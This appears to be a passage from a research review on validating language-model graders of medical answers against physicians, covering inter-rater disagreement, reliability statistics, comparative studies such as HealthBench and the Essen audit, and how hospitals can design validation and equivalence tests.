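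Interviews showed that the three psychiatrists wanted different things from an answer. The first began by asking whether it could hurt someone, and the second asked whether it would lead the person to seek help. The third gave a high score for "boundaries" only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 on this scale. Of the 170 answers that the first psychiatrist scored 4, the third gave 163 a 2. More training on the scale would not settle whether such a reminder is necessary.

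### Where the disagreement comes from

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians to find out why physicians disagree. The verdicts covered 29,511 cases, where a case is one answer judged on one criterion. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

The first analysis divided the variation in the verdicts into three parts. Differences between physicians, such as one being stricter than another, accounted for only 2.4%. Differences between criteria, some of which are easier to meet, accounted for 15.8%. The other 81.8% was at the level of the individual case.

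The 81.8% remainder includes real differences between good and bad answers as well as disagreement between physicians, because the statistical model has no separate term for the case. In the published figures, pairs of physicians disagreed about 22% of the time, which implies a variance within cases of half that, 0.11, out of a total of 0.18. Disagreement about the same case therefore makes up roughly 60% of all the variation, and differences in quality that physicians agree on make up about another 20 percentage points.

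Borgohain and Mariathas then tested possible predictors of disagreement, and most did not predict it well. The criterion being graded explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Removing the votes of seven unusually strict or lenient physicians changed the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Physicians did not seem to agree more within their own specialty, but this was a weak test because Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded.

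Missing information was one of the few factors associated with disagreement. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled conversations by whether they contained uncertainty that more information could resolve, or only genuine medical ambiguity. The odds ratios compare the odds of disagreement in each of these groups with the odds in conversations without uncertainty.

| Type of uncertainty | Cases | Physicians disagreed | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
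|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | – |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| Missing or unclear information | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

Borgohain and Mariathas stress that these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and conclude that much of the disagreement is structural. That may be too pessimistic, because a factor can explain little about which individual cases cause disagreement and still account for many of them. If supplying the missing information brought disagreement in the third group down to 13.2%, the rate across all three groups would fall by almost a third, from 19.2% to 13.3%. The comparison is observational, though, so conversations with missing information may also differ in other ways, such as the criteria that apply to them.

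Test cases should include the facts on which the verdict depends. For example, a fever that parents can watch at home in a three-year-old needs urgent assessment in a newborn. If the case doesn't give the child's age, two physicians may disagree about an answer only because they assumed different ages. Before using a case, researchers can have two physicians apply the rubric and explain any disagreement, then add any missing facts.

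Real patients leave things out, so a test set should keep some incomplete cases. For these cases, the rubric should specify how the graded model should handle the missing information, with a criterion such as "asks the child's age before giving advice". A vaguer criterion such as "responds appropriately" leaves each physician to decide whether asking was necessary. Borgohain and Mariathas found slightly more disagreement on criteria that called for value judgements. Their results give no reason to remove medically ambiguous cases, since physicians can agree that an answer should admit uncertainty even when they don't know the right treatment.

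### Is it enough to match physicians?

If physicians disagree this much, no grader can agree with all of them. Many researchers therefore argue that a grader need only agree with physicians as well as physicians agree with each other. HealthBench's GPT-4.1 grader roughly meets this standard. The argument has merit because it accounts for how hard the task is and doesn't require a level of agreement that every physician on the panel would fail to reach.

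But matching experts' agreement with each other is easy when that agreement is low. The psychiatrists' ICC on boundaries was only 0.087, which is almost no agreement, so a model would need to reach only that level with them.

Comparing the grader with an average can also make the ceiling look lower than it is. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from language models, two experts had a kappa of 0.40 on one of three measures. Across all three measures, two graders had kappas of 0.63 to 0.72 with the average of the experts' ratings. The study warns that this does not mean the graders outperformed the experts, because averaging removes some of each expert's individual error. If any two physicians' scores correlate at 0.40, the scores of a third, equally good physician would correlate at about 0.48 with the average of the other two. A fair comparison would therefore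 test the grader against the same panel as a physician who is not on it.

A majority vote can also overrule a physician who is right. If two generalists pass an answer and a kidney specialist rejects it because the dose is dangerous for this patient, the label becomes "safe", and a grader that catches the dangerous dose loses a point. In HealthBench, 94.1% of cases had exactly two physicians, so there is no majority in those cases when the two disagree.

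An error that all the raters share is the hardest to detect. Buckley and colleagues trained a grader called PrecepTron on physicians' scores and used it to grade GPT-5 as they gave the model more of each case. On all four cases with the detailed diagnostic rubric, GPT-5 earned at least 80% of the marks after about the first 40 words. They suspect that such rubrics reward good guesses as well as clinical reasoning. If so, physicians who applied the rubric faithfully would agree with each other and with the grader, and all of them would overrate the answer. PrecepTron's scores also reflect the preferences of the physicians whose scores it was trained on. Buckley and colleagues suggest retraining it on a different panel, such as specialists instead of generalists, to see whether a study's conclusions change.

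Matching physicians is therefore a reasonable minimum, but not a sufficient test. Researchers should also report the grader's results separately for cases where the panel was unanimous, because the difficulty of the task doesn't explain missing a danger that every physician saw.

### How many raters are enough?

Whether the typical panel of three in the MedJUDGE review is enough depends on how well single raters agree. If one rater's ICC is ρ and the raters' errors are independent, the reliability of the average of k raters is:

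reliability = kρ ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The psychiatrists' ICC across all scales was 0.269, so the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.807/1.538, or about 0.52. Jafari and colleagues use a common guide in which values below 0.40 are poor and values of 0.75 or more are excellent.

MedJUDGE's rule is to stop adding raters once the agreement figure changes by less than about 0.05, but it doesn't specify whether that figure describes single raters or their average. If it describes the average, the formula gives the number of raters at which the rule would stop. The table applies the rule to the psychiatrists' ratings and to two other studies. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) had four raters score models' replies to a user whose delusions were getting worse. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) had 8 to 10 experts rate each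 transcript of simulated counselling in Japanese.

| What the raters scored | ICC, one rater | Raters needed for 0.75 | Where the 0.05 rule stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations to a deluded user (*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*) | 0.593 | 3 | 4 raters, reliability 0.85 |
| All scales together (Jafari and colleagues) | 0.269 | 9 | 6 raters, reliability 0.69 |
| Boundaries (Jafari and colleagues) | 0.087 | 32 | 5 raters, reliability 0.32 |
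| Counsellor's handling of resistance (*Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*) | 0.03 | 97 | 2 raters, reliability 0.06 |

The rule works well when raters mostly agree. When they hardly agree at all, each new rater adds so little that a hospital following the rule would stop adding raters almost at once and be left with a standard that is stable but useless. A reliability figure for single raters has a similar problem, since it can settle at a low value. A hospital that adopts the rule should therefore also set a minimum reliability.

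The experts in the counselling study described the simulated clients as compliant, with little resistance, so there was hardly any handling of resistance to score. The researchers needed cases with more resistant clients, and adding raters would not have made up for the lack of them. A larger panel also helps little if its members all share the same training and habits, which is why MedJUDGE calls for a panel from several institutions in its highest risk tier.

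Not every expert has to rate every output. *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of tests for an ear condition, divided six experts into two panels and gave each panel about half the patients. Both panels also reviewed the same 20 patients, so the researchers could check whether the panels applied the same standard. A hospital could divide its summaries in the same way.

### When to report a range

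Some disagreements have a right answer. If a rater overlooked a line in the record, the raters can correct the label through discussion, and if the case lacks a fact, its writer can add it. But if the raters have the same information and still disagree after discussing the case, as the psychiatrists did over boundaries, a single label misrepresents them. Averaging a 4 and a 2 gives a 3, which neither psychiatrist would defend. Li, Akhtar and colleagues recommend reporting persistent disagreement as a range instead of forcing a consensus.

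Forcing raters to give one answer can also lead researchers to choose the wrong grader. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, point out that a rater who considers both "yes" and "no" reasonable still has to pick one. If the grader picks the other, the comparison counts that as an error. They propose letting raters mark every answer they find reasonable. In their test of five commercial models on toxic online comments, the usual method selected a grader that performed 34% worse than the one their approach selected. Nobody has shown that the difference would be as large in medicine.

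A range of harm rates can still support a decision. Suppose five physicians read 200 summaries. Six are harmful according to all five physicians, and 22 are harmful according to at least one, so the harm rate is between 3% and 11%. A hospital that accepts no more than 2% would reject the model by either standard. If its limit were 5%, the decision would depend on how many physicians must object before a summary counts as harmful. Guerdan and colleagues treat this kind of cutoff as a policy decision. The hospital should make it before anyone sees the grader's scores.

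## How closely do graders agree with clinicians?

Published results on how closely graders match a reference standard range from near-perfect agreement to little better than guessing. Some of this variation comes from differences between models, but much of it depends on what researchers asked the grader to judge and whose verdicts they compared it with.

### Strong results on narrow tasks

Croxford and colleagues had o3-mini score summaries of hospital records with the PDSQI-9, a nine-item rubric that covers qualities such as accuracy, thoroughness and organisation. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) between the model and the physicians was 0.818. Adding the model to the physicians' panel, or replacing a physician with it, did not significantly change the reliability of the scores. The model took 22 seconds per summary instead of ten minutes. However, o3-mini dates from January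 2025 and OpenAI has since replaced it, so the study is now mainly evidence that a model can do this job, not a validation of one that a hospital would buy today.

*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) reports close agreement on replies to real patients. At two Mayo Clinic sites, 112 surgical patients had 1,285 exchanges with a virtual assistant that answers questions about preparing for and recovering from a procedure. Two physicians separately sorted each exchange into one of four categories, based on whether the question was within the assistant's remit and whether the assistant handled it properly. They settled disagreements by discussion, with a third physician if necessary. The grader, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose the same category as the physicians 93.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.852.

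The researchers refined the grader's prompt on 132 simulated questions and did not change it when they moved to real patients. The prompt took the grader through the same decisions as the physicians, in order. The grader also received the passages the assistant had retrieved and could consult a separate library of approved clinical guidance.

The physicians considered 357 of the replies faulty. The grader caught 322 of these and missed 35 (9.8%). It also flagged 50 of the 928 replies that the physicians had accepted. These two kinds of error nearly cancelled out, so the grader put the assistant's accuracy at 71.1%, close to the physicians' 72.2%. A hospital could reasonably use this grader to track the assistant's accuracy from month to month. But if it relied on the grader to stop faulty replies, about one in ten of them would still reach patients. The 9.8% miss rate covers everything from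 vague answers to missed emergencies, so it does not show how often the grader misses something dangerous.

The assistant and the grader both run on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so if the model has a fact about a drug wrong, it may make the same mistake in the reply and in the grade. The physicians' labels would expose such shared mistakes, so the miss rate already includes the ones in this sample, but the rate could differ with another assistant or grader. The confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat all 1,285 exchanges as independent even though each patient contributed about 11 on average.

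Graders have done well on other tasks with a clear target. In MedFactEval, where clinicians list the key facts in advance, a panel of graders agreed with a panel of physicians with a kappa of about 0.81, and was statistically no worse than a single physician. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* describes a grader that checked diagnoses from people and from a medical AI agent called MIRA. The grader agreed with one physician on 96.5% of 200 cases. The differences were mostly about how specific a diagnosis had to be, such as whether "pneumonia" matched a vaguer label that also allowed for a tumour. However, the 96.5% is not corrected for chance and depends on a single physician's opinion.

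### Matching physicians who often disagree

Results on HealthBench look weaker. OpenAI measured a macro-F1 of 0.709 between its GPT-4.1 grader and physicians. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, repeated the measurement on 3,000 randomly chosen examples and got 0.707, compared with 0.681 between physicians.

These numbers are not comparable with an ICC of 0.818 or a kappa of 0.852, because random verdicts give a macro-F1 of about 0.5 rather than 0. When the grader and the physicians say "met" equally often, there is a simple conversion:

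κ = 2 × macro-F1 − 1

On this conversion, the kappa in the rerun is about 0.41 between the grader and physicians and 0.36 between physicians. Both are less than half the 0.852 in the Mayo Clinic study.

Part of that gap comes from the reference standard. Collaco and colleagues compared their grader with a verdict that physicians had agreed on, while HealthBench compares its grader with individual physicians, so physicians' mistakes lower the grader's score. If every criterion has one right verdict, and physicians make mistakes independently and at the same rate, the kappa between two physicians is the square of each physician's kappa with the right verdict. A kappa of 0.36 between physicians then implies 0.60 with the right verdict, so even a grader that was always right would get a kappa of only 0.60 against an individual physician, and a macro-F1 of about 0.80. This ceiling is approximate,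 because physicians do not really err independently and some criteria have no single right verdict. Still, a macro-F1 of 0.707 is more respectable if the maximum is near 0.80 than if it is 1.

The physicians' labels also cover only the 34 general criteria that HealthBench reuses across many conversations, not the tens of thousands that physicians wrote for single conversations. Agnoli and colleagues then used the same grader on the AI Overviews that Google places above its search results. They report that the Overviews earned 38.2% of the available points. Among Overviews whose rubric named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2% contained one. These results rest on GPT-4.1's verdicts on 41,180 criteria. The researchers' own coders had no clinical training, so no clinician checked the verdicts on the Overviews, and the 22.2% could be too high or too low.

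*MedHELM* (Bedi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of medical benchmarks, used a panel of graders that agreed with clinicians slightly better (ICC 0.47) than clinicians agreed with each other (0.43). BERTScore, an older program that measures how similar a text is to a reference answer, also did slightly better, with an ICC of 0.44. Since BERTScore cannot assess whether a dose is dangerous, agreeing with clinicians as well as they agree with each other is weak evidence of clinical judgement.

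### When verdicts match but reasons differ

A grader and a clinician can also agree on a verdict but disagree about what is wrong with the answer. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether graders can detect incomplete answers to patients' questions, meaning answers that leave out information a patient would need to stay safe. Such omissions are hard for patients to notice. For example, a patient reading about a drug's benefits may not know that the answer should also have warned of a dangerous interaction.

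The researchers tested three models as graders: Llama 3.3 70B, a medical model called OpenBioLLM-70B, and GPT-5 Mini. Each model graded answers using a three-point scale, a five-point scale based on potential harm, and a checklist specific to each question. In one dataset, MedExpert, clinicians had checked 540 answers to questions about pregnancy and young adults' mental health for omissions, and 34% of the answers were incomplete. The other dataset was 1,281 HealthBench conversations, of which 77% had incomplete answers.

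The main measure was the AUC, the chance that a grader gives a randomly chosen incomplete answer a worse score than a randomly chosen complete one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The graders' AUCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.56 on MedExpert and, excluding the checklist, from 0.50 to 0.66 on HealthBench. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have to read at least 90% of all answers, so the graders would save them almost no work.

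The same graders look much better on other measures. GPT-5 Mini with the checklist caught every incomplete answer in MedExpert, but only because it flagged practically everything. On HealthBench, its F1 score for finding incomplete answers with the five-point scale rose from 0.76 to 0.83 when the researchers added instructions to look for omissions and some examples scored by clinicians. But its AUC fell from 0.66 to 0.62, because it flagged more answers without getting better at distinguishing incomplete answers from complete ones. A program that called every HealthBench answer incomplete would have had an F1 score of 0.87, higher than either of the grader's scores.

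DeLucia and colleagues then compared the reasons behind the ratings. When a grader and the clinician both rated an answer incomplete, they gave the same main reason in only 24.6% of cases. Their reasons partly overlapped in 45.2% and were entirely different in 30.2%. In one case, a pregnant woman had asked about lifting weights. The clinician wanted the answer to warn against weights that could fall on her abdomen. The grader rated it incomplete because it didn't explain when to stop exercising or which conditions, such as pre-eclampsia, make weightlifting unsafe. Kappa and F1 scores would count this case as agreement because both ratings were "incomplete".

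This kind of coincidence can easily happen because almost any short answer leaves something out. A grader that objects to most answers will often reach the same verdict as the clinician without finding the problem the clinician found. A hospital that only wants to know what share of answers is incomplete may not need the reasons to match, but they matter a great deal in a system like CareGuardAI, which rewrites an answer that fails its checks. Such a system could add a paragraph on pre-eclampsia, pass the answer on the second attempt, and still leave out the warning that the clinician wanted.

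Most of the graders' false alarms were about details that the clinician considered optional. In about half or more of their misses, depending on the rubric, the graders showed no sign of having detected the clinician's concern. The finding on false alarms is consistent with the Mayo Clinic study, where half of the 50 false alarms were about replies that the grader judged too general.

These results are limited evidence about graders in general. GPT-5 Mini was the strongest model in the study, and the other two date from 2024. The researchers had GPT-4.1 apply the physicians' criteria to produce the HealthBench labels, so those labels did not come directly from clinicians. (They give GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians as 0.79, but OpenAI found 0.709.) GPT-5 Mini also decided whether each pair of reasons matched, using examples that two of the researchers had labelled, so the 24.6% is itself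 a grader's estimate. The MedExpert results are stronger evidence because clinicians marked those omissions themselves. But without a figure for how well clinicians agree on omissions, it isn't clear how much better a grader could have done.

### Newer graders on diagnosis and treatment

Buckley and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5, which are newer and more capable models. All three already have successors, but they are closer than o3-mini to what a hospital would use today. The researchers gave the models published rubrics for five clinical tasks and compared their scores with physicians' scores. Two scores counted as agreeing if they differed by no more than one point on a five-point diagnostic scale, or by no more than 10% of the maximum score on the other rubrics.

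| Task | Agreement between physicians | Best of the three graders |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation notes on teaching cases | 77% | 82% (Claude) |
| Diagnosis in real emergency patients | 88% | 91% (Claude) |
| Detailed diagnostic reasoning, 19-point rubric | 67% | 68% (Gemini) |
| Diagnosis in difficult published cases | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Decisions about managing patients | 95% | 84% (Claude) |

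The best grader matched the physicians on three of the five tasks, but it was not the same model each time, so a hospital would need to collect physicians' scores to know which one to choose. Choosing the wrong model could greatly reduce agreement. On the 19-point rubric, Gemini agreed with the physicians on 68% of answers, GPT-5 on 30% and Claude on 28%. GPT-5 gave those answers 59% of the marks on average, while the physicians gave them 74%.

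Claude gave the lowest marks of the three models on the difficult published cases, averaging 71% against the physicians' 88%. On the emergency cases it gave the highest, averaging 82% against the physicians' 78%. A hospital therefore could not correct the model's scores by adding a few points to all of them.

Training on physicians' scores was a more dependable remedy. Buckley and colleagues built their grader, PrecepTron, from a much smaller open model, Qwen3-32B. On the 19-point rubric, training on 93 scored answers from two cases raised its agreement with physicians from 46% to 61%, and its kappa from 0.62 to 0.80. On the difficult published cases, agreement rose from 82% to 92%, which equalled the physicians. On the emergency cases, agreement also rose, but kappa fell from 0.68 to 0.60, so the trained grader was not clearly better at telling good answers from bad ones there.

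A grader may agree acceptably with clinicians overall but poorly on the criterion that matters most. In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) had language models write second opinions on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Six physicians scored the opinions from 0 to 3 on criteria such as factual accuracy, management and safety. The grader was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The researchers tuned its instructions separately for each criterion on 80 cases, then tested them on up to 30 others.

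| Criterion | Average distance from physicians' scores (scale of 0 to 3) |
|---|---|
| Management plan | 0.50 |
| Differential diagnosis (the list of possible diagnoses) | 0.56 |
| Factual accuracy | 0.63 |
| Safety | 1.07 |
| Final clinical conclusion | 1.67 |

The last result is very poor. A program that gave every opinion a score of 1.5 would have done better, because it could never be more than 1.5 points out. Part of the error may come from a penalty included in the figures, presumably for missing scores. A single score for this criterion also has to cover clarity, agreement with the known diagnosis, use of evidence and proper expression of uncertainty. Tuning reduced the error on management from 0.89 to 0.50 but slightly increased it on safety.

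Bokov and colleagues then used the grader to rank eight models on 190 further cases. The best and worst models' final reports scored only about half a point apart, less than the grader's typical error on a single report. The ranking may still be sound, because averaging over 190 cases removes most random error, but averaging would not remove an error that consistently favours one model.

*Physicians and artificial intelligence diverge in evaluating large language models on real clinical cases* (Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison, in which more than 400 physicians at several centres rated language models' work on real patient cases. Bokov and colleagues say the physicians' ratings differed substantially from those of matched graders. Collaco and colleagues say the graders broadly agreed with the physicians but didn't capture all the clinical nuance. These descriptions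 can both be accurate, because a grader can rank answers in roughly the same order as physicians and still give them quite different scores. Collaco and colleagues think the study supports using graders to sort cases before physicians review them, but not to replace that review.

### Why the results differ so much

The studies varied in several ways at once, which makes it hard to isolate any single cause.

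| Study | What the grader judged | What it had to work from | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croxford and colleagues | Quality of record summaries | Patient's notes and nine-item rubric | Median of seven physicians | ICC 0.818 |
| Collaco and colleagues | Whether a reply was acceptable | Clinical guidance and decision steps | Physicians' agreed verdict | Kappa 0.852 |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Whether an answer met one criterion | Conversation and criterion | Individual physicians | Macro-F1 0.707 (kappa about 0.41) |
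| DeLucia and colleagues, MedExpert | Whether anything important was missing | Question and general or model-written criteria | Omissions marked by clinicians | AUC 0.49 to 0.56 |

Agreement likely depends partly on how specific the grading criteria are. Zhang, Li and colleagues at Google Research (2026) compared two ways of grading a health assistant that uses data from wearable devices. One grader applied general principles, such as whether a response was harmful. The other used RubricsTree, a collection of more than 100 yes-or-no checks, with a language model selecting the relevant checks for each question. Agreement with six experts had an ICC of 0.291 and a kappa of 0.431 for the general principles, compared with 0.876 and 0.787 for RubricsTree.

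The improvement was uneven. Kappa with the yes-or-no checks was a perfect 1.000 for questions about the user's health data but only 0.657 for requests for an explanation, presumably because checking a number is easier than deciding whether an explanation is good enough. The team was also testing its own product. If the model that selects the checks leaves out the one about drug interactions, the grader won't check for them.

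DeLucia and colleagues found a similar contrast. When the graders used the checklists that physicians had written for each HealthBench question, their AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. The researchers rightly set this result aside, because GPT-4.1 had used the same checklists to produce the labels. It shows that models agree with each other when they share a checklist, but not whether they agree with physicians. On MedExpert, where a language model had to write the checklist itself, the AUC was about 0.50. Graders seem to be much better at applying a checklist than at working out what it should contain.

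Detailed instructions can help when nobody has written a grading list for each case. Genovese and colleagues tested a GPT-4o grader on 94 sets of medical questions, correct answers and model outputs. On a scale of 0 to 3, its average error fell from 1.20 with a basic prompt to 0.94 with examples scored by experts, and then to 0.62 with scoring guidelines. GPT-4o is now an old model, and the last figure may understate the grader's error on new answers if the researchers refined the prompt on the same 94 sets. Examples alone help less reliably. When Buckley and colleagues added five scored examples to the prompt of Qwen3-32B, its agreement with physicians on consultation notes fell from 76% to 67%.

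Agreement also depends on the type of task, but the MedJUDGE review's ranges for documentation and complex reasoning are a poor guide to how much. The range for complex reasoning, 0.47 to 0.71, seems to run from MedHELM's ICC to HealthBench's macro-F1. If so, the range is wide mostly because it mixes two different statistics. A macro-F1 of 0.709 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.42, so the two ends may represent about the same level of agreement.

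Comparisons within a single study are safer, because the grader and the measure stay the same. They still show large differences between tasks and criteria, as in the results of Buckley and colleagues and of Bokov and colleagues. In the Rwandan study, even the best grader matched clinicians on only 4 of 11 criteria. Graders do well at checking whether an answer names a known diagnosis, so the differences don't simply separate paperwork from diagnosis. Graders have more trouble deciding how much credit an argument deserves or whether a conclusion is cautious enough.

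A grader's access to the patient's record probably also matters. The graders with the best results could check the text against the original notes or the relevant guidance, while those in DeLucia and colleagues' study had to rely on general medical knowledge to notice omissions. But none of these studies tested the same grader with and without the record, so the size of the effect is unknown.

There is even less evidence on how language affects agreement. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) found that the best grader's kappa on short German exam-style questions was 0.694, compared with 0.709 for physicians. German is well represented in the text that models learn from, so this result is weak evidence about languages that are not. In the Rwandan study, agreement varied with the language of the answers.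 Pakull and colleagues caution that agreement may also change with the model, the prompt and the criterion.

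## How should a validation study be designed?

Agreement varies so much with the task, the model and the prompt that a hospital has to test the grader on its own documents rather than rely on another hospital's result. An audit from Germany shows how much such a test can reveal and what a hospital would need to add.

### What happened when graders replaced the experts in Essen

Pakull and colleagues had six open-weight models grade four sets of German texts that experts had already rated. Language models had written all the texts except one discharge summary in each pair, which a clinician had written. A hospital can run open-weight models on its own computers, so patient records need not leave the hospital.

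| Texts | Format | Number | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of radiology, pathology and surgery reports | Pointwise, 7 criteria | 105 summaries | 3 or 4 clinicians each |
| Summaries of nursing notes | Pointwise, 10 criteria | 97 summaries | At least 4 raters each |
| Discharge summaries, one by a clinician and one by a model | Pairwise, 5 criteria | 35 pairs | 4 clinicians |
| Letters explaining a tumour board's advice to patients | Pass-or-fail | 710 sections | 2 oncologists |

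The researchers gave each model three prompts: the rubric alone, the rubric with rules from the experts' training manual, and the rubric with worked examples. They also tried a majority vote of three models. For each format, they took a grader that agreed well with the experts and worked out what would have changed if that grader had replaced the experts.

| Format | Grader | Effect of replacing the experts | 95% interval |
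|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | GPT-OSS-120B with examples | 57.2% of ratings changed | 48.5% to 64.8% |
| Pairwise | GPT-OSS-120B with examples | 41.7% of winners changed | 26.9% to 58.4% |
| Pass-or-fail | Qwen3-235B with rules | 10.2% of major or critical errors missed | 5% to 18% |

The changed ratings mostly went in one direction. On a five-point scale, GPT-OSS-120B rated almost every report summary as more succinct than the experts did, by an average of 1.31 points. It rated the same summaries 0.66 points too high for accuracy, and rated the nursing summaries about a point too low for thoroughness. For usefulness, it rated the report summaries too high and the nursing summaries too low, so a correction based on one kind of document would have made the ratings of the other worse.

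Some of the 57.2% would also have changed if a single clinician had replaced the panel. The audit's human benchmark was an average error of 0.53 points on report summaries and 0.82 points on nursing summaries, and most graders did about as well on the nursing summaries. Disagreement among clinicians is a weaker explanation for the pairwise result, because the human benchmark was 91% agreement with the majority verdict and no grader beat it overall.

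The 10.2% miss rate is based on few cases. Nine misses among 88 harmful sections would produce both that rate and its interval, so the other 620 or so sections probably had no major errors. Qwen3-235B also had the lowest chance-corrected agreement of any pass-or-fail grader, at 0.52. If that figure covers the same labels, the grader wrongly flagged roughly 200 sections, and fewer than a third of its flags were correct.

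Pakull and colleagues also found that pointwise graders diverged most from the experts where the experts were unanimous. This is partly because their measure compares the spread of the grader's scores with that of the experts. A grader's score of 3 has no overlap with the experts' scores if all four give a 4, but it matches one of them if they give 2, 3, 4 and 5. When the researchers instead measured the distance from the experts' median, the error was slightly smaller on the unanimous cases than on the others. The unanimous cases were therefore no harder for the graders, but disagreement among experts can't explain the errors the graders still made on them.

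Detailed rules worsened most models' pointwise ratings, even though the experts had trained with the same rules. But in pass-or-fail grading, the rules raised the error detection rate by 7 to 10 percentage points for four of the six models and lowered it by about 10 for another. Examples improved pairwise accuracy for all six models, but in pass-or-fail grading they raised one model's detection rate by 17 points and lowered another's by 15. No prompt improved any model's grading in all three formats. Genovese and colleagues had found that guidelines helped GPT-4o a great deal, so a prompt's effect should be tested each time.

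The audit covers one hospital, and 35 pairs of discharge summaries are too few for a precise result. It includes no closed models, such as those from Anthropic or Google, and all six graders date from 2025. It also used different texts for each grading format, so it isn't clear whether pairwise grading is harder in general or whether these discharge summaries were hard to compare.

### What to settle before anyone sees the scores

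Before testing the grader that flags discharge summaries omitting a recorded drug allergy, the hospital should write down the intended use and the results the grader must achieve. It might require the grader to miss no more than 5% of the omissions and to flag no more than 10% of the complete summaries. It needs both limits because a grader can reach any detection rate by flagging more summaries. The Essen team chose its pass-or-fail grader by detection rate alone and ended up with the one that agreed least with the experts overall.

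If the hospital sets the limits after seeing the results, it will be tempted to choose limits that the grader happens to meet. It will be similarly tempted when choosing the measure, and computing accuracy, kappa and F1 and then reporting only the best of them is a weak test.

The cases used to choose the model and write the prompt should not reappear in the test. Pakull and colleagues compared 19 combinations of model and prompt, and picked the best using the same texts that produced the final figures. The best of 19 noisy results is probably partly due to luck, so the real miss rate on new letters may well be above 10%. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, counts even informal changes, such as rewording the prompt after reading a few disagreements, as contamination. Refining the prompt on separate cases, as Collaco and colleagues did, avoids the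 problem.

The test should also use the exact model version, prompt and number of runs planned for daily use. In Essen, repeated runs of the same pass-or-fail grader disagreed on 6.5% to 10.3% of verdicts on average, depending on the model. If a hospital validates the majority verdict of three runs but uses only one run in practice, it has not tested the grader it uses.

### Breaking down the errors

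Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. GPT-OSS-120B rated the Essen report summaries 1.31 points too high on succinctness and 0.48 points too low on thoroughness. A team that trusted these ratings might add text to summaries that clinicians already found too long. Reporting the average error and its direction for each criterion would reveal this problem, which an overall agreement score would hide.

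The study should also report results separately for unanimous cases and for each level of severity. Li, Akhtar and colleagues found that none of the 49 studies in their review had tested whether the grader judged severity correctly. Suppose a test set has 100 harmful summaries, 10 with a critical error and 90 with a major one. A grader that misses five major errors has the same 5% miss rate as a grader that misses five critical errors. If a critical error counts ten times as much as a major one, the weights add up to 190, so the first grader misses 2.6% of the weighted harm (5/190) and the second misses 26.3% (50/190).

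The weight of ten is a judgement about patients, so clinicians should choose it before the test. They should also set a separate limit for missed critical errors, because a good score on many moderate errors could outweigh a few deadly misses. The 10.2% from Essen combines major and critical errors, so a hospital cannot tell from it how many of the missed errors were critical.

### Measuring decision impact

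Decision impact is the number of conclusions that change when the grader replaces the expert panel. Individual ratings can change without changing the conclusion, as the Essen discharge summaries show. The experts preferred the clinician's summary in 84.6% of their verdicts and the model-written one in 7.4%, and called the rest a tie. The grader, GPT-OSS-120B, rated the clinician's summary better in 66.3% and the model-written one better in 33.7%. More than 40% of the individual verdicts changed, but both sets of verdicts would lead a reader to conclude that clinicians wrote the better summaries.

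Suppose the hospital had instead decided to pilot the model if its summaries won or tied at least 30% of the comparisons. The model would have passed by the grader's verdicts, with 33.7%, but failed by the experts' verdicts, with 15.4%.

A validation study can directly measure how often using the grader instead of experts would change a decision. The researchers list the decisions that the scores will inform, such as which of three models to buy or whether a new version may replace the old one. They then make each decision from the experts' scores and again from the grader's. To see how stable the result is, they can repeat the comparison on many random resamples of the test cases. It also helps to repeat the comparison with each clinician's scores in place of the grader's, using the rest of the panel as the reference. If a single clinician would change the decision as often as the grader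 does, the panel is too small for the question, and the grader isn't the main problem.

### Showing equivalence

Many studies report that using a grader made no significant difference, as Croxford and colleagues did for the reliability of their panel's scores. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a small study will rarely find a significant difference even when one exists, and collecting less data therefore makes it easier to report no difference.

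Equivalence testing assumes that the grader is not equivalent until the data show that it is. Researchers first set an equivalence margin, the largest difference that would not matter. They then calculate an interval for the real difference. The grader counts as equivalent only if the whole interval lies inside the margin.

In their Rwandan study, Williams and colleagues set an equivalence margin in advance. They compared graders with clinicians using the odds ratio for giving a higher score, where 1 means no difference, and chose a margin of 0.80 to 1.25. For scores on individual criteria, the margin was 0.20 points on a five-point scale. They judged a grader equivalent if at least 95% of the probability lay inside the margin, lenient if at least 95% lay above it, and harsh if at least 95% lay below it. Any other result was inconclusive.

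| Grader | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 (0.71 to 1.08) | Inconclusive |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 (0.31 to 0.34) | Harsh |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.81 (5.37 to 6.29) | Lenient |

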